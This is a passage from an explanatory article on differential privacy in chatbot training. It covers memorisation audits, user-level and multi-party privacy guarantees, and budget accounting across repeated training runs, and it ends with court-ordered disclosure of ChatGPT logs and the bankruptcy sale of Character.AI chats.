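| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2. When the researchers asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2. Allowing five attempts raised both models' rates by roughly a quarter, so differential privacy did not seem to give extra protection against repeated attempts.

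Differential privacy may not explain the whole difference between the models. Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Meta's Llama 3.2 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

These results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If a passage was in exactly five training sequences, the guarantee for all five together is ε = 10 and δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷. If a model trained without those sequences would still continue the passage correctly one time in 22,000, because the wording is fairly predictable, VaultGemma could continue it correctly every time without breaking that guarantee.

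Unpredictable text must appear more often in the training data before the guarantee allows a model a substantial chance of reproducing it. In one of the examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that identifies a file, and completed it correctly. A model that had never seen the hash would have practically no chance of guessing the rest, so the guarantee would allow a success rate of only about four in ten million with five copies and 0.8% with ten. If the guarantee is correct, the hash was probably in more than ten of Google's sequences. This is plausible, because five is only the minimum number of occurrences in the Pile, and Google may have sampled the same document several times.

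Nobody outside Google can check this, because the training data are not public. Diwan and colleagues do not know how often, if at all, each passage occurred in the data. Google could count the copies and test whether the model reproduces rare passages more often than the guarantee allows.

The researchers also looked for personal details by sending VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", using six templates and ten common first names. They then searched the web for the details it produced. Two replies matched real people, and one of these replies gave an employee's full name and correct employer.

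Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that these two matches do not prove memorisation. A model can combine a common name with a well-known employer by chance, and without the training data nobody can tell whether it did so here. The 1% rate is also less informative than it looks, because at least 140 of the 200 queries were repeats. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and the researchers used a setting that always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

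A company could reduce verbatim copying by deleting duplicate passages before training. This would not help the vet, whose 13 conversations describe the same illness in different words. She needs a limit on the combined effect of everything she has written.

### Training with a limit for each user

DP-SGD normally clips the gradient of each example separately, so the effects of several messages from one user can add up. Suppose three of the vet's messages are in the same batch, each with the gradient (3, 4) from the earlier example. Clipping reduces each gradient to (0.6, 0.8), so together they add (1.8, 2.4), which has a length of 3. Noise meant to hide a change of 1 is too small to hide her combined contribution.

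*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways to fix this. Both start by capping the number of examples from each user.

In the first method, the company trains on the capped dataset with ordinary DP-SGD but adds more noise. The amount of noise depends on the cap, since a user who reaches the cap could have all of her examples in one batch. Charles and colleagues show how to calculate the noise needed for a chosen user-level ε.

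The second method draws random users instead of random examples. For each selected user, the program averages the gradients from several of their examples, clips the average once, and adds it to the total. The vet's three messages have an average gradient of (3, 4), which the program clips to (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. She cannot change the total by more than 1, however many messages she has written. The program then adds noise and updates the model as usual.

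The first method needs user IDs only until the company has applied the cap, so the company can delete them before training begins. The second needs a code linking each user's chats throughout training. If a company de-links its chats before applying a cap and without assigning such a code, it can use neither method and so cannot offer the stronger guarantee.

If the cap is high, the company has to add enough noise to protect its heaviest users, but a low cap discards much of their data. Emails from the energy company Enron, which researchers often use as test data, show how uneven contributions can be. In the version prepared for *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), half of the senders had two emails or fewer, while one had 5,049. With a cap of ten, training would use about 0.2% of that sender's emails.

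Researchers had developed per-user clipping for federated learning, in which phones compute updates to a shared model without sending their raw data to the company. In 2024, the two groups separately tested the method for language models trained in data centres.

Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on two datasets. One contained 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other contained about 708,000 news articles from 8,759 websites, and the researchers treated each website as a user. Drawing users and drawing examples both produced better models than no fine-tuning. Drawing users worked at least as well as drawing examples in every Stack Overflow test, and better in many of the news tests.

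They also found that when drawing examples, a cap near the median number of examples per user worked well on both datasets. When drawing users from Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was better to increase the number of users in each batch, up to 512, before taking more than one example from each.

These results are more reliable for comparing the methods than for estimating what ε a company could achieve. Charles and colleagues shuffled the data but calculated ε for independent random sampling, and they warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data this way. For the news articles, they also calculated ε as if there were ten times as many websites.

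Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, mainly its smallest version, on 240,173 text sequences from the Enron emails, with each sender as the unit of privacy. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Sampling users gave a perplexity of 28.32 at ε = 8 and 33.36 at ε = 1, while sampling examples gave 28.51 and 33.50. Without differential privacy the perplexity was 18.64, so the choice of method mattered far less than the noise both methods needed.

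The researchers also tried an algorithm with the best theoretical results at the time, which adds less noise when users' gradients are similar. For this to help, most gradients had to differ from each other by no more than about a tenth of the clipping threshold. In the real data, they differed by about the full threshold. People write about different things, so the theory's assumption that all records come from the same distribution did not hold.

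Ganesh and Charles write that user-level privacy needs significantly more noise than protecting single examples, and that this problem worsens as models grow. They focus on fine-tuning an existing model because training a whole model privately might take too much computation, and fine-tuning is more likely to need private data from a particular field. In the 2024 paper, drawing users had its greatest advantage when privacy was strong, but Ganesh and Charles list strong privacy as an exception for the news articles.

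Later work has concentrated on preparing the data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating artificial data privately, includes limits on user contributions among the steps for preparing a dataset. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) examines how much memory a program needs when data arrive continuously, since it may have to remember which users have reached their cap. *Hybrid-PDP* (November 2026) aims to enforce a limit for each record and one for each user at the same time.

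### People in other users' chats

A user-level guarantee gives some protection to people who are not users. Suppose the vet's brother has never used the chatbot, and only her chats mention his debts. Removing all her data would remove everything the company has about those debts, so the guarantee for her data covers them too, with the same ε.

The protection weakens when several users write about the same person. Thirteen of the vet's clients might each ask the chatbot whether to worry that her hands shake. If the company guarantees ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per user, the rule for groups, now applied to users instead of sequences, gives the vet no guarantee for what those 13 clients wrote about her. Their chats would stay in the dataset even if she opted out of training or closed her account. Doctors, teachers and others who deal with many people are the most exposed.

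*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies training examples that belong to several people. One of its examples is an email in which Alice tells Bob she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If a company assigns each email only to its sender, removing Bob's data leaves Alice's email in place. Chua and colleagues assigned the Enron emails this way, so their guarantee covered the emails a person sent but not those they received.

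Ganesh and colleagues assign each email to its sender and all its recipients. Their guarantee compares two datasets that differ only in the text of the emails one person sent or received, which may be completely different. A company could tell Bob that someone with the trained model would learn nearly the same things if the company had trained it with different text in every email he sent or received.

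This guarantee covers the content of the emails but not the pattern of who wrote to whom. A stricter definition would remove the person and every email that involves them from the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues did not use it because existing algorithms for it are too slow even for modest models. They think attacks exploiting the difference are unlikely on realistic data, but leave this as an open question.

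The training program again needs to cap the number of examples per person, but now each example counts towards the cap of everyone involved in it. The basic method sorts the examples by the number of people involved, starting with the fewest. It then goes through them in order and keeps an example only if nobody in it has reached the cap.

Suppose a company applies this to four chats with a cap of one:

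- A client asks for a recipe. This involves only the client, so the program keeps it first.
- The vet's letter to the bank mentions her brother. Neither has reached the cap, so the program keeps the letter.
- The brother pastes the same letter into his own chat. The program rejects it because both he and the vet have reached the cap.
- The client asks about the vet's shaking hands. The program rejects this too.

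Under the simpler guarantees, the brother's copy would remain after the company removed the vet's data. The copy counts towards her cap as well as his under this guarantee.

Capping how many records each person can appear in makes the dataset smaller and less representative. Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on about 1.7 million scientific abstracts, treating each as belonging to all its authors. With a cap of two abstracts per author, the program kept 370,019, or about 22%. With a cap of three, it kept 475,831, or 28%. A much slower search for the largest possible selection found only about 1% more, so the losses come mainly from the cap rather than the simple method.

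The method also tends to keep examples that involve few people. In the experiment, papers with more authors tended to be better training data, and losing them harmed the model about as much as reducing ε by 30% or more. In a chat service, the method would tend to keep recipes and drop conversations about families, colleagues and patients, even if the company most wanted the model to improve at those conversations.

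*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to very large datasets by letting many computers select examples at once. In each round, the program proposes examples for each person and accepts one only if it passes a calculation for every one of its owners, which keeps everyone below the cap.

Both methods require knowing who each example belongs to. An email lists its sender and recipients, and a scientific paper lists its authors. Ganesh and colleagues assume this information is readily available, but note that it may not be for other data, such as photographs, where someone would first have to identify the faces. A chat identifies the account that wrote it but doesn't list the people it describes.

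To protect people mentioned in chats, a company would have to work out who "my brother" and "our vet" are, then record every chat that mentions them. Any mention it missed would not count towards that person's cap, so the published ε would be too low for them. The company would also create an index of who said what about whom, including people who never signed up.

Masking names doesn't require an index, but it doesn't provide a comparable guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Brown and others, write that de-identification has proved increasingly inadequate. Masking would also make the index harder to build, because once the company has replaced the vet's name with a placeholder in 13 clients' chats, its program can no longer easily tell that they are all about the same person.

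## Several training runs on the same users' data

Even a guarantee that covers everything a user has written, such as "this model has ε = 2.45 per user", usually applies to only one training run. If a company trains a new model every few months and the vet keeps using the chatbot, her chats may be in the training data for all of them. Her risk depends on what someone could learn from all those models together, along with any spam filters, safety tools or usage reports that the company builds from her chats.

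According to Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) in *DPolicy*, organisations generally report differentially private releases one at a time, which misses the combined risk. In their example, an attacker knows that a person's data went into either both of two models or neither. If a separate attack on each model leads to a 75% belief that the data was used, combining the two raises the belief to 90%, because odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. This can happen even if the two models have entirely different purposes.

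### Eight runs at ε = 2.45

Suppose a company trains eight models on the vet's chats with the full-batch settings from the earlier example, but clips and adds noise per user. Each run then has ρ = 0.1, which converts to an ε of about 2.45 at a δ of one in a million. Adding the eight values of ε gives 19.6, with a total δ of eight in a million. If the company adds the values of ρ first, it gets 0.8, which converts to an ε of about 7.45 at a δ of one in a million.

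The second total is lower for the same reason as with repeated queries: the worst case is very unlikely to happen in every run.

| Runs on the same user's chats | Sum of the ε values | ε from joint accounting | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 92.1% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 4.90 | 3.52 | 97.1% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 9.80 | 5.10 | 99.4% | 62.4% |
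| 8 | 19.6 | 7.45 | 99.94% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 49.0 | 12.5 | 99.9996% | 99.96% |

The last two columns use joint accounting and ignore δ. One model can multiply an observer's odds that the company used the vet's chats by at most 11.6. Eight models together can multiply them by about 1,700, which could take an observer from nearly sure that her chats were not used to nearly sure that they were.

An exact calculation helps a little. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes Gaussian differential privacy, which assigns each release a parameter μ. The total μ for several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. Each of the eight runs has a μ of 0.447, so the total is 1.265, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.4. A belief that starts at 50% can still rise to 99.8%.

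If the company wants ε = 2.45 to cover all eight models, it has to plan for this before the first run. Each run can then have a ρ of only 0.0125, which takes about 2.8 times as much noise and gives each model an ε of 0.84 on its own. The company also has to record the ρ of every run. An outsider cannot derive 7.45 from the eight published pairs of ε and δ alone, because procedures with the same pairs could have a total ε close to 19.6.

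### Which runs count towards the total

The total privacy loss depends on whose chats each run uses and on whether a later model is trained on those chats again. In the table below, every private run has ρ = 0.1 and protects all of a user's data.

| How the company trains | Runs that count for the vet | Her total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Eight runs that include her chats, either the same ones or new ones each time | 8 | 7.45 |
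| Eight separate groups of users, with one run for each group | 1 | 2.45 |
| Eight runs, three of which include her chats | 3 | 4.37 |
| Seven private runs and one without differential privacy, all on her chats | 8 | no finite total |
| A second model that starts from the first and trains on her chats again | 2 | 3.52 |
| A second model that starts from the first and trains only on other users' chats | 1 | 2.45 |
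| A second model trained on the first model's answers to invented prompts | 1 | 2.45 |
| A second model trained privately on the first model's answers to users' stored prompts | 2 | 3.52 |

Using only new chats in each run does not reduce a user's total privacy loss, because removing the vet from the data would still change all eight runs. Using only new chats would help if the privacy unit were a message, since each message would enter only one run.

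Training each run on a separate group of users reduces the total ε. Under a rule called parallel composition, releases computed from disjoint parts of a dataset have a total ε equal to the largest single ε instead of the sum. The company has to assign users to groups so that one person's chats do not affect which group other users are in.

Training each model on a separate group of users is an inefficient way to save privacy budget if the company knows in advance how many models it will train. With an eighth of the users in each group, the same noise is eight times as large relative to the average. Training all eight models on everyone with a total ε of 2.45 makes the noise only 2.8 times as large. Separate groups make more sense when the company doesn't know how many models it will train.

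With overlapping data, the total varies between users. The company can promise 4.37 to everyone only if it makes sure that nobody's chats enter more than three runs.

A single run without differential privacy removes the limit on total privacy loss, because nothing bounds how much that model can reveal about the vet. The guarantees for the other seven models still hold, but they don't cover all eight together. Adding more noise to later runs cannot fix this. A company that has already trained on chats without differential privacy can therefore offer a finite lifetime total only to users whose chats it has never used that way.

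Starting from an earlier model does not in itself add privacy loss. If the first run was differentially private and the second uses only other people's chats, the second run is post-processing with respect to the vet's data.

Companies often make a smaller, cheaper model by training it on an older model's answers. By the same reasoning, this is post-processing if the prompts are public or invented. Training on the replies in stored conversations is not post-processing, because the chatbot wrote them in response to users' private messages. A reply to the vet's letter about her illness, for example, contains much of what she wrote.

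### Outside information and saved models

Combining the models with outside data does not change any of these totals. Outside data affect only an observer's starting odds, as with a single output.

This holds only if the outside data do not derive from the vet's chats. A topic report based on those chats is another release and counts toward the total, as does a model that a partner builds from copies of them.

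Withdrawing an old model does not remove its privacy loss from the total, because an attacker may have kept a copy or saved its replies. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) experimentally compares an attacker who has several successive versions of a model with one who has only the latest. Luo, Pan and colleagues note in *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) that earlier research had found that releasing several models trained on overlapping data makes membership inference more effective.

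### Filters and odometers

Companies rarely know in advance how much privacy budget each future run will need. If one model performs poorly, they may decide to use less noise when training the next. Standard composition rules assume that every run's ε was fixed beforehand, so they do not automatically cover such decisions.

Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this problem in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). An odometer tracks the privacy loss so far, and a filter enforces a hard privacy budget, here by blocking any training run that would exceed it.

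For example, a company might cap each user's total ρ at 0.8. After three runs at 0.1 each, it could use 0.4 on an important model. That would leave 0.1 for one more run, after which the filter would block further training on those users' chats.

Adding up ρ remains valid when the company chooses each run's ρ after seeing earlier models, because ρ is based on Rényi divergence, which allows simple filters. Some more precise methods lose this advantage, including f-DP, which describes privacy by the trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines the obvious f-DP filter, which keeps combining these trade-offs and stops when the result crosses the budget. This filter can let the total privacy loss exceed the budget, even for the combination of random batches and Gaussian noise that DP-SGD uses.

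A filter could also examine the outputs and allow more releases if earlier ones revealed little. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, prove that this can permit arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee. Their proof uses specially constructed sequences of releases, so the gain for ordinary model training may be much smaller.

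They also warn that natural-looking rules of this kind can break differential privacy, because the decision to stop depends on what earlier releases revealed. A company therefore cannot justify an extra run just by testing its old models and finding little leakage.

### Counts that update all the time

Some releases continue indefinitely, such as a live count of how many times users have asked about Parkinson's. Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum studied this setting, called continual observation, in 2010.

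Suppose the company updates the count every minute for two years, about a million times. Each question affects every later total, so adding fresh noise to each total would divide the privacy budget about a million ways. The company could instead add noise to each minute's count of new questions and sum the noisy counts. At ε = 1, the error in the final total would have a standard deviation of about 1,450.

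A better method adds noise to the totals for blocks of one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, up to the whole period. Each question falls into 21 blocks, and the company can calculate any running total by adding at most 20 block totals. If it divides the budget among the 21 block sizes, the error in each running total has a standard deviation of at most about 133.

The guarantee in this example covers one question. Someone who asks 50 times has a total ε of 50. The method also depends on building new totals from old ones, which a company cannot do with separately trained models.

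### Systems that allocate the budget

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system from Columbia University that manages privacy budgets for companies that keep training models on new data. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, such as one for each day. Training a model adds to the privacy loss of only the blocks it uses. When a block reaches its limit, Sage stops using it for training, while new blocks start with a full budget.

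If a company trains one model a week on the previous four weeks of data, with ε = 0.25 for each model, each day's data go into four models, for a total ε of 1, and are then no longer used. The company can continue this schedule indefinitely without any day's data exceeding that total.

The vet's protection depends on how the company defines a block. With daily blocks, Sage protects individual messages or clicks, and the vet, who writes every week, has data in many blocks. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledge that protecting users is more meaningful but much harder to sustain. Their design also allows one block per user, but then the company gains new privacy budget only when new users join.

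PrivateKube, by Luo and colleagues, adds privacy budgets to Kubernetes, widely used software that allocates processors and memory in data centres. A job frees its processor when it finishes, but the privacy budget it used is gone permanently. PrivateKube therefore unlocks the budget for each block of data gradually, so that early jobs cannot use all of it, and gives a job either the full amount it requests or nothing.

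PrivateKube can protect single events, users, or everything a user does in a set period such as a day. In tests on Amazon reviews, protecting users took more privacy budget and more data than protecting events. The system can deny a training job access to data, but it assumes that programmers have implemented differential privacy correctly, so it would not stop a job that adds too little noise.

Later systems share out the budget differently. *DPack* (2022) tries to fit in as many useful jobs as possible, whereas PrivateKube aimed for fairness between jobs. *Cohere* (2023) introduces user rotation, in which the company stops using the data of people whose budgets are used up and replaces them with new users. *Big Bird* (2025), which manages budgets across websites, keeps a filter on each device for each period. It checks several limits at once and deducts from all of them or none, so a request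 that fails one check doesn't use up budget under the others.

*DPolicy* lets a company enforce many privacy budgets together, for example one for everything about a user and a smaller one for health data. Küchler and colleagues designed it because a single total for a large organisation tends to be too high to offer meaningful protection. One of their sample policies allows ε = 10 per user for ordinary statistics and ε = 100 once machine learning is included. They justify larger values for models by pointing out that known attacks often achieve less than the theoretical worst case. This may be a reasonable judgement of risk, but a total of ε = 100 gives a user practically no formal guarantee.

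Separate privacy budgets for sensitive topics, such as health, are also hard to apply to chats. A database query may use only the column for age, but a language model trains on the whole conversation. Unless the company first removes every mention of health, each training run has to count against the health budget too.

### Budgets that renew

Some companies refill the privacy budget every day or month so that it doesn't run out. Suppose a company trains one model a month at ρ = 0.1 and advertises "ε = 2.45 per user per month". That can be true, but the total ε for a user who stays is 9.3 after one year and 24.2 after five. *Cohere* argues that refreshing users' budgets "fundamentally undermines the guarantees" of differential privacy. More precisely, the monthly guarantee still holds, but the user's total privacy loss has no fixed limit.

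Apple provides the best-documented case. In 2016 it announced that it would use local differential privacy to collect data such as new words and emoji from people's devices, but it did not publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the value by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching what it prepared to send (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

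Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2. The system allowed several pieces a day, so the four uses that Apple had first announced could add up to 16 a day:

- new words: two records at ε = 2
- links into apps: ten records at ε = 1
- emoji: one record at ε = 1
- search hints: one record at ε = 1

App links did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone software the researchers examined, it was 14.

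The allowance grew every day, and any unused part carried over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days could send 20 emoji records over the next two days. The permitted total therefore had no upper limit, and at 16 a day it would reach 5,840 after a year.

IAPP's *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* reports that Apple defended its practices. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, from December 2017, explains that the company protects individual events, such as typing one emoji. Apple sends no device identifiers, and it discards IP addresses and any links between records on arrival. After that, it cannot tell whether two records came from the same person.

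If Apple does this reliably, nobody can combine one user's records from the stored data, and the practical risk is far below what a total of 5,840 would allow. But users have to trust Apple to discard the links on its servers, and local differential privacy is meant to make such trust unnecessary.

Apple later published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*. A copy archived in February 2022 gives an ε of 2 or 4 per contribution and one or two contributions a day for each feature. If each listed feature has its own allowance, the total ε is 38 a day. Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months and does not state a lifetime limit on ε.

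The larger numbers do not necessarily mean less noise. For new words, Tang and colleagues found that the software reversed each bit with probability 1/(e² + 1) and counted this as a privacy parameter (ε) of 2. Apple's 2017 article gives ε = 4 for the same probability.

Apple has since added secure aggregation, in which two servers each receive a share of every report that is meaningless on its own, and together they can recover only the combined result. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes using it on groups of 150,000 devices to learn what people photograph at popular places. The guarantee covers one table of results, and Apple lists accounting for privacy loss across several tables as a next step. Its researchers had already proposed tracking the privacy budget on each device in *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022).

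For its Apple Intelligence features, Apple polls opted-in devices about common prompts and about which of its artificial emails most resemble the real emails on the device. Its description of this system gives neither an ε nor a total. Apple also writes that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, so its accounting problem differs from that of a company that trains on chats.

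Even a correct sum is misleading if the software adds the wrong noise. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine of Apple's mechanisms on two recent versions of macOS, which found violations in five. The violations affected 87% of data collection in the older version and 68% in the newer one. Some settings had switched off the local noise, leaving records exposed to anyone with access to the logs before aggregation. The researchers also recovered visited websites and emoji signals from iPhone logs that had leaked online.

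### Opting out and deletion

A user's total stops growing once her chats are left out of future runs. If the company excludes all of the vet's chats from the last five of the eight runs, her total stays at ρ = 0.3, or an ε of 4.37, instead of rising to an ε of 7.45. The company can still build later models from the first three without adding to her total, as long as the new training data excludes her chats.

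An opt-out may not achieve this immediately. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, which leaves open whether older ones can enter the next run. If a company has kept a de-identified copy of the vet's chats and can no longer tell that she wrote them, the copy may enter runs after she has left, and the company cannot count those runs towards her total.

Retention periods limit how many models can be trained on a particular chat. With two training runs a year, a chat kept for five years could be used in ten runs, for a total ε of 8.4. Keeping it for one year would allow two runs, for a total ε of 3.52. But neither period limits the total ε for a user who keeps writing, because her new chats replace the expired ones.

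Anthropic's training policy for people without accounts sets no fixed period for keeping training data. The company considers, among other things, how long the data are useful for future models, how long models trained on them remain in service, and how long it may need to be able to reproduce a model's behaviour. A person can ask for deletion, but Anthropic describes this right as limited and the process for training data as complex.

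Deleting the vet's stored chats protects them from theft and keeps them out of future training runs. It does not change models the company has already trained, or recall copies of those models or the replies they have generated. Her total privacy loss stays the same because it covers what the company has already released.

The company could withdraw a model and train a replacement without a user's data. This would stop people from sending new prompts to the old model, but anyone who had saved a copy could compare the two. If the first model had ε = 2.45 and the replacement uses none of the user's data, the total ε for both models is still 2.45. Without differential privacy, no such limit applies, and the differences between the models might reveal what the company removed.

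## Uses of chat data that the guarantee does not reach

A total ε for all of a company's models limits what people can learn about the vet from those models, but not what someone can learn by opening her chats. The training program needs her letter to the bank in readable form, and the letter stays in storage however much noise the program adds. In the formal definition, her chats are part of the input D, and the guarantee covers only the output M(D).

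Users therefore have to trust not only the company but also its contractors, and sometimes a court or whoever buys the company.

### Reviewers, safety teams and advertisers

Staff and contractors may read conversations to rate answers, look into complaints or find out why the chatbot made a mistake. A reviewer who knew the island would recognise the vet from her letter even without her name. A confidentiality agreement lets the company punish leaks but does not prevent them. Contract workers for Meta have shown users' chats to reporters.

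Some uses of chats cannot work with differential privacy because their purpose is to single out individual users. A safety team, for example, may look for a user who is planning an attack. Suppose its filter flags 99% of accounts that contain a threat and 0.1% of those that don't. Adding a threat to someone's chats then makes their account 990 times as likely to be flagged, so if δ is zero, ε must be at least ln 990, or about 6.9. At ε = 1, a filter that flagged 0.1% of accounts without threats could flag at most 0.27% of those with threats.

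A memory feature saves facts from a user's earlier conversations and adds them to her later prompts. The vet may want the chatbot to remember that she treats cattle, and replies that would be almost the same without her data would be useless to her.

Targeted advertising can reveal the subject of a chat to outsiders. If a clinic pays to show an advert only to people who have asked about tremors, and the vet clicks on it and books an appointment, the clinic learns what she asked about. The company could still truthfully say that it does not give chats to advertisers.

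The limits on all these uses come from the company's policies, its contracts and the law. A thief who ignores these limits and copies the stored files gets the letter itself, perhaps with the vet's account details, without having to attack the model.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to hand over chats even if the users have nothing to do with the case. In September 2023 the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases now form a single proceeding under Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main question is whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use, which US law permits without a licence. The news publishers also allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles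 word for word, and asked for chat logs as evidence.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs and must decompress them before it can search their text, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked for 120 million. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, and OpenAI then spent about two and a half months removing identifying details from the sample.

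In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in her *Order* of 7 November 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why users were not adequately protected by de-identification and an existing protective order, which restricts how the parties use each other's evidence. She also cited a case in which music publishers obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. She made no exception for users who had opted out of training.

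OpenAI's objections (2025), filed on 24 November, made several arguments:

- **Relevance.** By the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations might support their claim, or between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million.
- **A narrower alternative.** Search terms would find those conversations without exposing the others. In an earlier case about a weight-loss app, a judge had ordered searches instead of the release of all the chats of 2,500 users.
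- **Precedent.** In *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations without checking which were relevant. It held that a protective order was not enough.
- **The Anthropic case.** Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so the court there never had to decide whether to compel it.
- **Re-identification.** Readers can still trace de-identified text to people, as the *Times*'s own reporters had done with the AOL search logs.

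In its last argument, OpenAI told the court that de-identification is "insufficient on its own to guarantee anonymity". The evidence on re-identification supports that statement better than it supports the claim in OpenAI's privacy policy that information "no longer identifies you", although the policy claim is about analytics.

Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that he agreed three safeguards were together sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and placing them under a protective order. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret and possibly illegal recordings, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method, and he accepted that conversations unrelated to the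 publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's fair-use defence.

The three safeguards protect users in different ways. The smaller sample reduces the number of people exposed. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs and the sample were random, each conversation would have a one in a thousand chance of being included, and someone with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance that at least one was in it. The publishers actually chose the conversations from a list of metadata. But a small sample does not protect the people in it. Dwork and colleagues rejected this same "lottery" when they discussed δ.

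De-identification makes people in the sample harder to recognise, and the protective order restricts what the recipients may do if they recognise someone anyway. The order works only if every recipient obeys it and keeps the files secure. By late November 2025, other plaintiffs had also demanded to inspect all 20 million conversations.

The case has since moved on to its main question, fair use. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule on it without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In a filing of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

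That is about one case per 830,000 conversations, which supports OpenAI's complaint that nearly all the logs had nothing to do with copying. But OpenAI now uses those same unrelated conversations to argue that copying is rare, which supports Stein's view that they were relevant. OpenAI could have calculated the rate from its own searches, but the publishers would then have had to trust its search tools.

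In July 2026, news publishers in a copyright case against OpenAI asked the court to sanction the company for hiding and destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The publishers accuse OpenAI of, among other things, deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

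Wang's order would have been the same even if OpenAI had trained every ChatGPT model on users' chats with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written to its users, and OpenAI stored those conversations regardless of how it trained its models. If OpenAI had also used differential privacy when training on news articles, ChatGPT might have copied fewer of them, but the publishers would still have wanted the logs to check whether it had copied any.

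A differentially private count could have replaced part of the evidence. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 per conversation, OpenAI could have reported the number of cases (24) with a typical error of about 1.4. But the publishers could not have used a noisy count to identify the copied articles or check how OpenAI had counted.

### The sale of Character.AI

Stored chats can also change owners. Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell its platform, including users' accounts and conversations.

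Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a court filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot replied that it would not share them without "explicit permission", but the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal data if it sold the business. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court then ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

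On 16 November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed three days earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without new consent from anyone. Character.AI's privacy promises to the buyer would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards. Character.AI also asked to keep the buyer's financial backer secret (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*), but the judge made it name the backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

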